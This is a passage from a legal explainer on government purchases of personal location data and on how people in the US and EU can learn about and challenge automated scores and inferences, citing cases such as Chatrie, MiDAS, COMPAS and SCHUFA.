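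Alito's best point is that card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a clinic as clearly as phone location data can, yet *Miller* still lets police get bank records without a warrant. Gorsuch, who would scrap the third-party doctrine, also asked why location data is "not truly shared" when bank records are. Kagan relied on *Carpenter*'s answer that location records reveal much more and that people don't really choose to create them. That answer is less convincing for card payments than for the paper cheques in *Miller*.

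Lawyers disagree about how far the *Chatrie* ruling goes. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) treats it as a sharp limit on the third-party doctrine, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers it mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The holding covers only phone location records, but Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use could apply to much of the other data that apps collect.

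### Does it matter that the agency paid?

Google handed over its data because a warrant ordered it to. A Webloc search also finds the phones inside an area, but its data comes from a company willing to sell it.

The *Chatrie* opinion doesn't discuss purchases, and both sides of the warrant question can quote it. Early on, Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which suggests that compulsion matters. In her summary, she wrote that police intrude when they "access" the records, and that it made no difference that a technology company had handed them over.

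Before *Chatrie*, agencies took the view that they needed no warrant for data they bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as covering such data. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, also used Venntel's phone data, reasoning that phone users had agreed to share their locations with apps. In 2021 the inspector general who oversees the agency warned that courts might not accept this reasoning, because *Carpenter* had rejected a similar argument about phone companies. *Chatrie* makes the warning look sound, since Location History users had also given permission.

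Agencies have two other arguments. One is that a warrant protects people from the state's power to compel, and nobody compels a broker to sell data. A shopkeeper may give the police his security video, and a friend may tell them what he heard in confidence. But the lack of compulsion can't settle the matter by itself, because the Court has found searches where nobody was compelled. The agents in *Katz* recorded the calls themselves, and in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) officers pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street.

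The other argument, that agencies buy only what any company could buy, has support in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985). An undercover officer had bought magazines at an adult bookshop, and the Court held that he had neither searched nor seized anything. But the bookseller was selling his own magazines, while a broker sells a record about someone who has no part in the sale. The market also isn't open to everyone, because an ordinary person can't log in to Webloc and look up a neighbour.

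Gorsuch's approach leads to a different answer because he asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. He compared a Google user to a driver who gives his car keys to a valet and still owns the car. A valet may not sell the car to the police, and on this view an app may not sell its users' location data without their permission. But Gorsuch relied on Google's terms, which called the data "your" information and let users edit and delete it. If the terms of Ana's weather app let it keep and sell her location data, she has a weaker claim to own it, so his approach might protect people least from the companies with the worst terms.

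The case for requiring a warrant seems stronger. Without one, police who need a judge's approval to get two hours of data from Google could buy months of similar data from a broker. A court could still rule for the agencies by treating the sale as an ordinary purchase, as in *Macon*, or by holding that intelligence work has its own rules, since *Carpenter* did not address national security. The Ninth Circuit did not resolve the question in *United States v. Yang* (2020), where police had searched a commercial database of licence plate sightings. It decided the case on the narrower ground that the driver had kept a rental car past its return date.

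It was still unclear on 2 November 2026 whether the government can buy personal data from brokers after *Chatrie*. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) answered "Maybe" that day in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*

#### What would change if a purchase were a search

A ruling that the government needs a warrant to buy data could block some searches entirely, because some courts won't approve warrants that cover everyone in an area. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held geofence warrants unconstitutional in August 2024. According to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine*, a federal judge in Mississippi has since upheld the rejection of FBI warrant applications for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a cell tower. If a Webloc search of an area needs a warrant and no valid warrant can cover everyone there, police in those states couldn't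 run the search except in an emergency. Until courts require a warrant for purchases, agents who can't get such a warrant have more reason to buy the data.

A ruling that the government needs a warrant to buy data would limit immigration enforcement less than criminal investigations. The main penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence at a criminal trial, and in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this penalty generally doesn't apply in deportation hearings. ICE could therefore still use much of the data it had bought without a warrant.

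### Congress and the states

Congress could settle the question without waiting for the Court. It would have to close a gap in a 1986 law that forbids phone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, but mostly lets them give private parties records other than the contents of messages. A broker can receive those records and sell them to an agency. Many apps aren't covered by the law at all.

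The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Senator Wyden and others introduced in 2021, would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying data taken from people's accounts and devices, including location data. It would also bar them from buying data that the seller got by deception or by breaking a website's terms, a provision aimed at companies such as Clearview AI. The House passed a version in April 2024, 219 to 199. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that American agencies would lose access to data that foreign adversaries could still buy. The Senate never voted on it.

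Supporters have pressed for a ban on such purchases whenever Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act comes up for renewal. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The government also collects Americans' messages with those foreigners this way, and the FBI can search them. Privacy advocates want to require a warrant for those searches too, but an amendment to do so failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. The security agencies value Section 702 highly, so each renewal gives their critics a chance to bargain.

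Section 702 was due to expire on 12 June 2026, and it lapsed after Congress failed to renew it. A week before the deadline, seven Republican senators joined Democrats in blocking the renewal, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) attributes the Republican defections to members who wanted changes to the law. The House then failed to pass even a short extension before its recess. Privacy concerns were only part of the reason, as Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he couldn't pass. It also notes that the lapse may be temporary.

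The lapse did not stop agencies from buying data, because they don't need Section 702 to do so. If anything, it improved the reformers' bargaining position, since restoring the authority would take new votes.

In 2025, Montana became the first state to forbid its officials to buy data as a way of avoiding a warrant. Since October of that year, state and local agencies there have not been allowed to buy sensitive personal data, including precise locations, from brokers. To get it, they need a warrant, a court-issued subpoena, the person's consent or a recognised exception such as an emergency. A state can't impose such a rule on federal agencies, so an ICE officer in Billings can still use a tool that the city's police may not.

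Maryland and Oregon restrict the sellers instead. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bars the companies it covers from selling sensitive data, including precise locations. Since January 2026, Oregon has banned the sale of data that locates someone to within 1,750 feet. Such bans can reduce what federal agencies can buy, because brokers have less to sell to any customer.

### Pressure on the sellers

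The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought several cases against location brokers. In January 2024 it announced an order barring X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive locations such as clinics and places of worship. The FTC alleged that X-Mode had not told users of its own apps that their locations would go to government contractors for national security purposes. That allegation undermines the claim that people consent to such sales, since users can't agree to something they weren't told about.

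In December 2024 the FTC acted against Mobilewalla, which had collected data from advertising auctions even when it lost the bidding. The FTC also acted against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which supplied data to ICE and CBP. The Gravy Analytics order bans the sale of sensitive location data but exempts some national security and law enforcement uses. Venntel exists to serve those uses, so the order restricts the company's sales to commercial customers more than its sales to government.

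Phone companies have sold locations too, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint nearly $200 million in total for selling middlemen access to customers' locations without making sure that the customers agreed. The companies argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury before they had to pay. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and two others ruled against Verizon and T-Mobile, so the Supreme Court took up the dispute in 2026. The justices had to consider how the commission may impose a fine, not whether carriers may sell locations. The answer also matters to brokers, because regulators will probably seek fewer fines if they must go to a jury for each one.

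The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a broader rule in December 2024. It would have treated many data brokers as credit reporting agencies, which may sell reports only for purposes listed in federal law and must investigate errors that people dispute. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under the Trump administration.

### What a warrant rule would not reach

Even if the Supreme Court required a warrant for every purchase of location data, most of the government decisions in the earlier cases would continue unchanged. The Fourth Amendment mainly governs how officials get information. It usually doesn't limit what they conclude from information they hold lawfully. In *Kyllo*, taking heat readings of a house was a search even though the officers still had to infer what was happening inside, but the inference itself was not the search.

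California's fraud scores, Palantir's ELITE and BI's Hurricane Score all rely at least partly on records that the government or its contractor already held. No warrant rule for purchases would have stopped any of them or made them more accurate. ICE would probably also keep buying names and addresses from Accurint and CLEAR, because *Chatrie* concerns movements and *Miller* still covers many business records.

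Ana's case falls in between. Suppose the broker works out her address before any agency asks for it and sells only "12 Mill Lane". The benefits agency receives no record of her movements, although the broker used months of location data to find the address. If the rule covers only coordinates, brokers can avoid it by doing the analysis themselves and selling the result. If it covers everything derived from coordinates, officials would need to know how a broker arrived at each address, which brokers don't generally disclose. A benefits office is also not a police force, and courts have often applied looser standards to inspections that aren't for criminal investigation.

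A warrant rule also wouldn't protect public posts. People can't reasonably expect the government not to read opinions they publish to the world, so an officer who scrolls through a student's posts, or a company that sorts them for ICE, probably isn't conducting a search. The main legal protection for these posts is the First Amendment, which Judge Young applied in *AAUP v. Rubio*. It limits what officials may do to people because of their opinions, but generally doesn't require officials to get a judge's permission before reading the posts.

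## How can a person in the United States find out about an inference and challenge it?

American law gives people no general right to know that a company's inference influenced an official decision. Their narrower rights depend on the product, the agency and their immigration status. Suppose Ana lives in Ohio and a federal housing voucher pays most of her rent. The local housing agency buys the broker's file and writes that it is ending her voucher because it could not confirm her residence.

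### Correcting the company's file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to regulate credit bureaus, would help Ana most. An office that ends a benefit because of a "consumer report" must name the company that supplied the report and tell the person that she can get a free copy and dispute it. If she disputes it, the company generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. Ana would learn where the address came from, and the broker would have to correct its file.

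The Act covers The Work Number, Equifax's payroll database, so Vanessa Muniz Gerena could sue under it over the false jobs on her record. Ana's broker would probably answer that its addresses aren't consumer reports. A consumer report must contain information that bears on something like a person's creditworthiness, reputation or way of life, and somebody must use that information, or collect it for use, in decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, jobs or certain benefits. Brokers write contracts that forbid customers to use a product for those decisions, then treat the product as outside the Act. LexisNexis does this with Accurint, and Thomson Reuters does it with CLEAR.

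Writing on behalf of consumer lawyers, Wu (2023) objected in *NCLC Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers* that Equifax, Experian and TransUnion all sell financial information about people this way. She wanted regulators to consider what a broker knows, or has reason to believe, about how its clients use the data. The consumer finance bureau's withdrawn rule would have moved in that direction. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reported that brokers had argued the Act doesn't currently cover them. When the bureau dropped the rule, its acting director, Russell Vought, said it no longer matched the bureau's interpretation of the Act (The Hill, *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*, 2025).

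The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects addresses less than other data, because it lets credit bureaus give government agencies a person's name, addresses and employers without the usual conditions. The Act also doesn't help someone whom ICE arrests at an address from Accurint, since an arrest isn't a decision about credit, a job or a benefit.

Some people can't sue in federal court even when the Act applies. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion, whose software compared only first and last names, had marked him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them had no right to sue in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent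 their reports to any business. People in that position can't sue there until the mistake reaches someone who may act on it.

Ana would have more options in California. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a company for their personal data are generally entitled to its inferences about them too. Since 2026 Californians have also been able to submit a single deletion request that goes to every broker registered with the state, without knowing which ones hold their data. Brokers may still keep some public records and data that the credit reporting law covers.

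### Correcting the government's file

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see the records that federal agencies keep about them, ask for corrections, and sue if an agency refuses. It doesn't apply to Ana's housing agency, which is local. If she received a federal disability benefit, she could use the Act against the Social Security Administration.

The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, with limited exceptions for citizens of some allied countries. A foreign student therefore generally has no right under the Act to correct a report that describes her as a supporter of terrorism. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can also exempt many of their files.

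The Privacy Act was written for files that an agency holds and searches by name or number. When an ICE officer looks someone up in a company's database and acts on the entry without saving it, the agency may have no record to show that person. When an agency does correct a record, it must generally tell others it disclosed the record to, but it doesn't have to tell the broker that supplied the incorrect information.

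The Privacy Act also limits compensation to financial loss, as the Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). The Social Security Administration had given transport investigators the records of Stanmore Cooper, a pilot who had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities. He sued over the distress the disclosure caused him.

### When must an agency explain a score?

Ana has a better chance of finding out why she lost her voucher, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments and required a hearing before the state stops them. Federal housing rules also give voucher holders a hearing and let them see the documents relevant to their case. If Ana's agency refuses to show her the broker's file, it can't rely on the file at the hearing.

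These rights are less useful when the agency can't explain the result. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score from SAS Institute, whose software compared pupils' test results with those it predicted from their earlier results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal, but SAS kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. He reasoned that SAS could keep its method secret, but that the district must stop using it for dismissals if a secret method couldn't meet the constitutional standard. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could independently verify.

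Idaho used its own formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of those budgets fell sharply. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. Once the lawyers in *K.W. v. Armstrong* got access, they found that its designers had thrown out about two-thirds of their historical records because of errors and implausible entries. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and the state agreed to replace it.

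In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence even though the defendant could not find out how his risk score was calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, although he denied taking part in the shooting itself. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. The vendor, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed the information it used. The court said that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

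The court did require warnings in reports that include COMPAS scores. They must tell judges that:

- the vendor has kept the weighting secret
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- developers need to keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change

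Judges must also not treat the score as decisive, and must explain what else supports the sentence.

The results depended largely on whether the score decided the case. That distinction gives agencies an easy defence, since an official can nearly always name another reason for the decision. The warnings may also do little, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know how much to discount it.

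### How Michigan accused 40,000 people of fraud

Even if Ana gets an explanation, she still owes the late fees on her rent. Michigan's unemployment office spent nearly nine years in court over its mistakes, which left an unusually full record of who pays for them.

By 2010, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, to plan and manage a new system, and FAST Enterprises to build it. The new system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013.

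The Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, by Judge David Lawson, describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with people's claims and looked for discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a claimant who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post was guilty of fraud by default.
3. It found fraud if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also said that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
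4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it could go on to take her tax refunds, and then the office took part of her wages.

Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed sets of rules, called logic trees, that the office had written, and it could not judge intent.

Some discrepancies came from "income spreading", which divides a person's pay for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. CSG had recommended it for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. A man who earned $6,500 in January, lost his job and claimed benefits in February and March would appear to have been working for $500 a week while he claimed. Lawson later equated the practice with falsified evidence.

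Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in 2013 after leaving a job. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the office found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted she had deleted the office's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

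MiDAS made more than 50,000 fraud findings before the office switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the often-quoted 93 percent error rate was for findings that no human had reviewed. The state's first review confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, and its estimate later rose to about 40,000 people, so staff must have approved many of the others. This is unsurprising because examiners applied the same logic trees as the software.

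Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and Carr writes that many still fail credit checks. In September 2015 a federal labour official told the office's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations.

### Three lawsuits

| Lawsuit | Defendants | Result |
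|---|---|---|
| *Zynda v. Arwood* | Officials of the unemployment office | The state suspended collections and reviewed its fraud findings, but paid no damages |
| *Cahoo v. SAS* | Three contractors and 19 of the office's staff | Four claimants settled for $180,000 |
| *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* | The office itself | The state paid $20 million to about 3,200 people |

The United Auto Workers and others brought *Zynda* to change how the office worked and did not ask for damages, AP (2017) reported. Michigan also passed a law that forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer.

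#### Cahoo and the vendors

Cahoo and other claimants sued in 2017 under a federal civil rights law that allows claims for damages against people and companies acting for a state, but not against the state itself. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let only one of their claims proceed, that the office had taken their property without fair notice and a hearing. The court noted that "MiDAS did not create itself" and refused to let the defendants blame the computer.

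SAS Institute, the company behind Houston's teacher scores, left the case in 2020. Its law firm, BSP (2020), reported that the district court found no link between SAS's software and the claimants' injuries.

The evidence against CSG was mixed. CSG had advised the office to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of innocence and to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it had also recommended writing clearer questionnaires and having an examiner review the software's recommendations, and the office did neither. In the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Lawson noted that the state had relied on CSG to develop the tender document, which required software that could decide cases "without staff intervention". He held that a jury could find the harm foreseeable.

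FAST argued that it had only followed instructions. State witnesses agreed that the office alone controlled the rules but disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped write the forms. Lawson thought FAST's argument on this point was stronger than CSG's, but not strong enough to end the case. He also rejected FAST's claim that it had acted in good faith, because state law already required the office's representatives to examine claims.

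Because the Constitution mostly binds governments, the claimants also had to show that the two companies had acted as part of the state. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) held that they had. The companies' employees worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager.

The companies therefore lost most of the legal arguments but paid very little. Lawson had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone whom MiDAS had accused, so the companies faced claims from four people instead of thousands. Their cases were complicated. Kristen Mendyk, for example, conceded that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake.

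The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) weakened the claimants' position. Two supervisors, one of them Moffett-Massey, claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases clearly established that what they did was unlawful. The court agreed. By then it was clear that the office had sent all four claimants notices and offered them appeals months or years before taking any money, though the court didn't decide whether the notices were good enough. The vendors had no such immunity, but a jury might have drawn the same conclusion about the notices.

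The four plaintiffs settled within months for $180,000, less than half of one percent of the $47 million that MiDAS cost. Lawyers for FAST and CSG both said their clients would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Because no jury heard the case, it set no precedent on how much blame belongs to a company that builds what an agency orders.

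#### Bauserman and the state

In December 2014 the office accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the office took his tax refund the following June while his appeal was still open. In September 2015 it declared its own findings void and returned the money. Bauserman and others sued in state court under Michigan's constitution.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, people suing the Michigan agency had to win twice at the state's Supreme Court. In 2019, the court ruled that the six-month deadline for such claims ran from the day the agency took someone's money, which let Bauserman continue but excluded people who had sued too late. In 2022, four of the seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the law already gives them an adequate remedy. The other three disagreed,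 and two of them argued that only the legislature may create a right to such damages.

The state settled three months later, and a judge approved the payments in January 2024. They average about $6,250 per person before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone would get back more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. The settlement covered people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). As a result, only about one in 12 of the people falsely accused qualified.

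People wronged by a federal agency can't count on a similar ruling. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the US Supreme Court nearly ended damages claims made directly under the federal Constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains. Someone whom ICE wrongly detains may still be able to sue the government for an ordinary wrong such as false imprisonment. Ana is in a better position because the federal civil rights law allows claims against local bodies. If her housing agency stopped paying her rent without a hearing, she could ask it to cover the late fees.

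### Visas and immigration arrests

A visa applicant abroad has almost none of these rights. American courts generally won't review a consul's refusal, the law keeps visa records confidential, and the government doesn't have to explain a refusal on criminal or security grounds.

Sandra Muñoz, a US citizen, spent years trying to learn why the consulate in San Salvador had refused a visa to her husband, Luis Asencio-Cordero. The government at first cited only a legal provision about people who intend to commit crimes. After she sued, it said the consulate believed he belonged to the gang MS-13, partly because of his tattoos. The couple's expert said the tattoos had nothing to do with any gang. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that her marriage gave her no constitutional right to challenge the refusal. Courts may still step in when a refusal burdens a citizen's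 own constitutional rights, but even then they ask only whether the government has given a reason that looks legitimate and honest, not whether the reason was correct.

People already in the country can do more. They can have a hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, and a detained person can ask a federal court to order her release, as Rümeysa Öztürk did. But the immigration judge mainly considers whether the government may deport the person, which rarely requires ICE to explain how it found her. If officers go to the wrong house because of the software and then release the people inside, those people usually don't get a hearing.

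Congress has also barred federal courts from hearing most challenges to the government's decision to start deportation proceedings. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that people who are in the country unlawfully generally can't stop their deportation by arguing that officials singled them out for their politics. The associations in *AAUP v. Rubio* avoided part of this problem by suing over a policy instead of one person's case, but that approach requires an organisation with members and lawyers.

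### Who checks the agencies?

Few people could afford Cahoo's six years in court, so independent checks inside the government matter more. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos on artificial intelligence. M-25-21 sets rules for "high-impact" uses, in which software's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. By April 2026, agencies had to test such systems, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and offer people human review or an appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. Under M-25-22, which covers purchases, agencies must include contract terms that let them monitor what they buy.

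The memos replaced Biden administration rules that had also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The new rules dropped that duty, so a person may have a right to appeal without knowing that AI was involved. The new rules also exempt national security systems and don't cover an agency that buys a list of addresses without using AI. An official can also conclude that a score is only one factor among several, as the Wisconsin court did. A person can't sue an agency for ignoring a memo.

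Agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, and outsiders know what BI's Hurricane Score takes into account from DHS's list. These lists can also expose rule violations. According to *WIRED*, the list DHS published in January 2026 showed that ICE was using its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, without having finished the impact assessment required beforehand.

Several offices that could have acted on this information have shrunk. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. That helps explain why the board's account of the FBI's data purchases came from its staff. In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly everyone in three offices that handled complaints, including its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. After a lawsuit, DHS said the offices would continue with far fewer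 people.

EPIC and three individuals sued DHS in July 2026, alleging that it had quietly withdrawn its privacy policies, including a 2023 directive on face recognition. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the complaint, they also allege that DHS records people who watch or protest against its operations, stores the information in a system for screening travellers, and has cancelled some people's fast-track airport privileges in retaliation. If they are right, a person may first learn that DHS has a file on her when she loses those privileges.

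Much of what the public knows about these tools therefore comes from outsiders. Freedom of information requests produced the ACLU's location records and the evidence that ICE had adjusted its detention software. These requests are slow, though, and agencies may withhold investigative techniques and companies' confidential information. In a 2019 case about how much money shops took in food benefits, the Supreme Court widened the exception for companies' confidential information by ruling that a company needn't show that disclosure would cause it substantial harm.

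In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported on hacked DHS files, which showed that the department had hired four companies to predict trends in incidents from 911 calls, and four more to catalogue the physical characteristics of passengers approaching airport security. People should not have to rely on a hack to learn about public contracts, and a passenger would not have learned from the files what the software had inferred about her. She might not find out through a freedom of information request either, because the federal law applies to agencies and not to the companies that supply them.

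## Does European law hold both the company and the state responsible?

EU law generally covers both the company and the state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds companies and most public bodies, and it treats a conclusion about an identifiable person as that person's data. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is a "controller". A controller needs a legal basis, must keep the data accurate and must answer the person's questions. If Ana lived in Vienna, the broker that sold her address and the benefits agency that bought it would each be a controller.

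The company and the state could each still claim that the other had made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company that sells scores could reply that it decides nothing, and its customer could reply that an employee, not a computer, made the decision.

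### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

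The Wiesbaden judges put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court found that SCHUFA's scores met all three conditions of Article 22. The word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, software produced the score, and the effect was serious because the German judges had found that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

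The Court also considered what would happen if a score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation required for an automated decision, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe her the explanation but generally couldn't give it, since it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The judgment places the duty on SCHUFA, which has that information.

It also makes such scoring unlawful, whether or not anyone complains, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has explicitly consented.

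#### The limits of the judgment

The ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score. The Court relied on the German judges' description of what banks do, according to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to 96 of every 100 claimants who score above 80, and to three of every 100 who score below. The office could hardly deny that it draws strongly on the score. If it stops payments to only 40 of every 100 high scorers, it can say that officials weigh other evidence, an argument the Wisconsin court accepted in the COMPAS case. To contest this, a claimant needs figures that only the office has.

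The judgment also concerns a finished score. A broker that sells raw coordinates has calculated nothing about the person, so the buyer makes the inference and is responsible for it. An inferred address falls between a score and raw coordinates. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's location or movements, so the broker's conclusion about Mill Lane could count as profiling. But Ana's agency sent officers before it suspended her benefit, and it would say that it relied on their visit rather than on the broker's conclusion.

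Governments can pass a law that authorises automated decisions, but it must respect the GDPR's basic principles, including accuracy, and let people contest the result and have a human intervene. According to the law firm Michalsons, the SCHUFA case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law permitted the scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

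### What the company has to explain

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data and why it produced that result. A complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data about her. For Ana, that could be "We would have listed your own flat if your phone had spent most nights there." She would then see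 that the software assumed people sleep at home.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austrian law normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. CK therefore has a right to make the company that scored her explain how it did so, while Houston's teachers could at most stop their employer from using a secret score.

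The right has been slow to work, though. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. The case, which began over a €10 contract, went back from the CJEU to a Vienna court more than five years after the ruling.

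### Does the rule reach the state?

Article 22 applies to benefit offices and tax authorities as well as banks. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so a government can use automated fraud scores if parliament passes a law with safeguards. Under the GDPR, Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have needed such a law, and claimants could have asked for a person to look at their case.

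#### The police

A separate EU directive from 2016 covers the police. Like the GDPR, it forbids decisions made solely by computer that seriously harm a person, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. But it doesn't give people the GDPR's right to information about the logic behind a decision, and police may refuse access to a file to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check the file. The SCHUFA ruling is about the GDPR, so it doesn't settle whether a score that police rely on is a decision under the directive.

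Companies that sell to the police generally remain under the GDPR, and regulators have fined both Clearview AI and a police force that used it. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has been harder to punish than the police. It has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, and in 2023 the French regulator added €5.2 million because the company hadn't complied.

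#### National security

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the GDPR doesn't govern what an intelligence service does with data. But in *Privacy International* (2020), the CJEU held that EU law applies when a state makes phone companies pass customer data to its intelligence services, because the companies are processing the data. By the same reasoning, a broker that sells location data to a spy agency would have to obey the GDPR even though the agency doesn't. A regulator could therefore act against the broker if it learned of the sale, but even the bodies that oversee intelligence services seldom hear about such sales.

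The European Convention on Human Rights still binds the services, and people can bring cases under it before the European Court of Human Rights.

#### Passenger data

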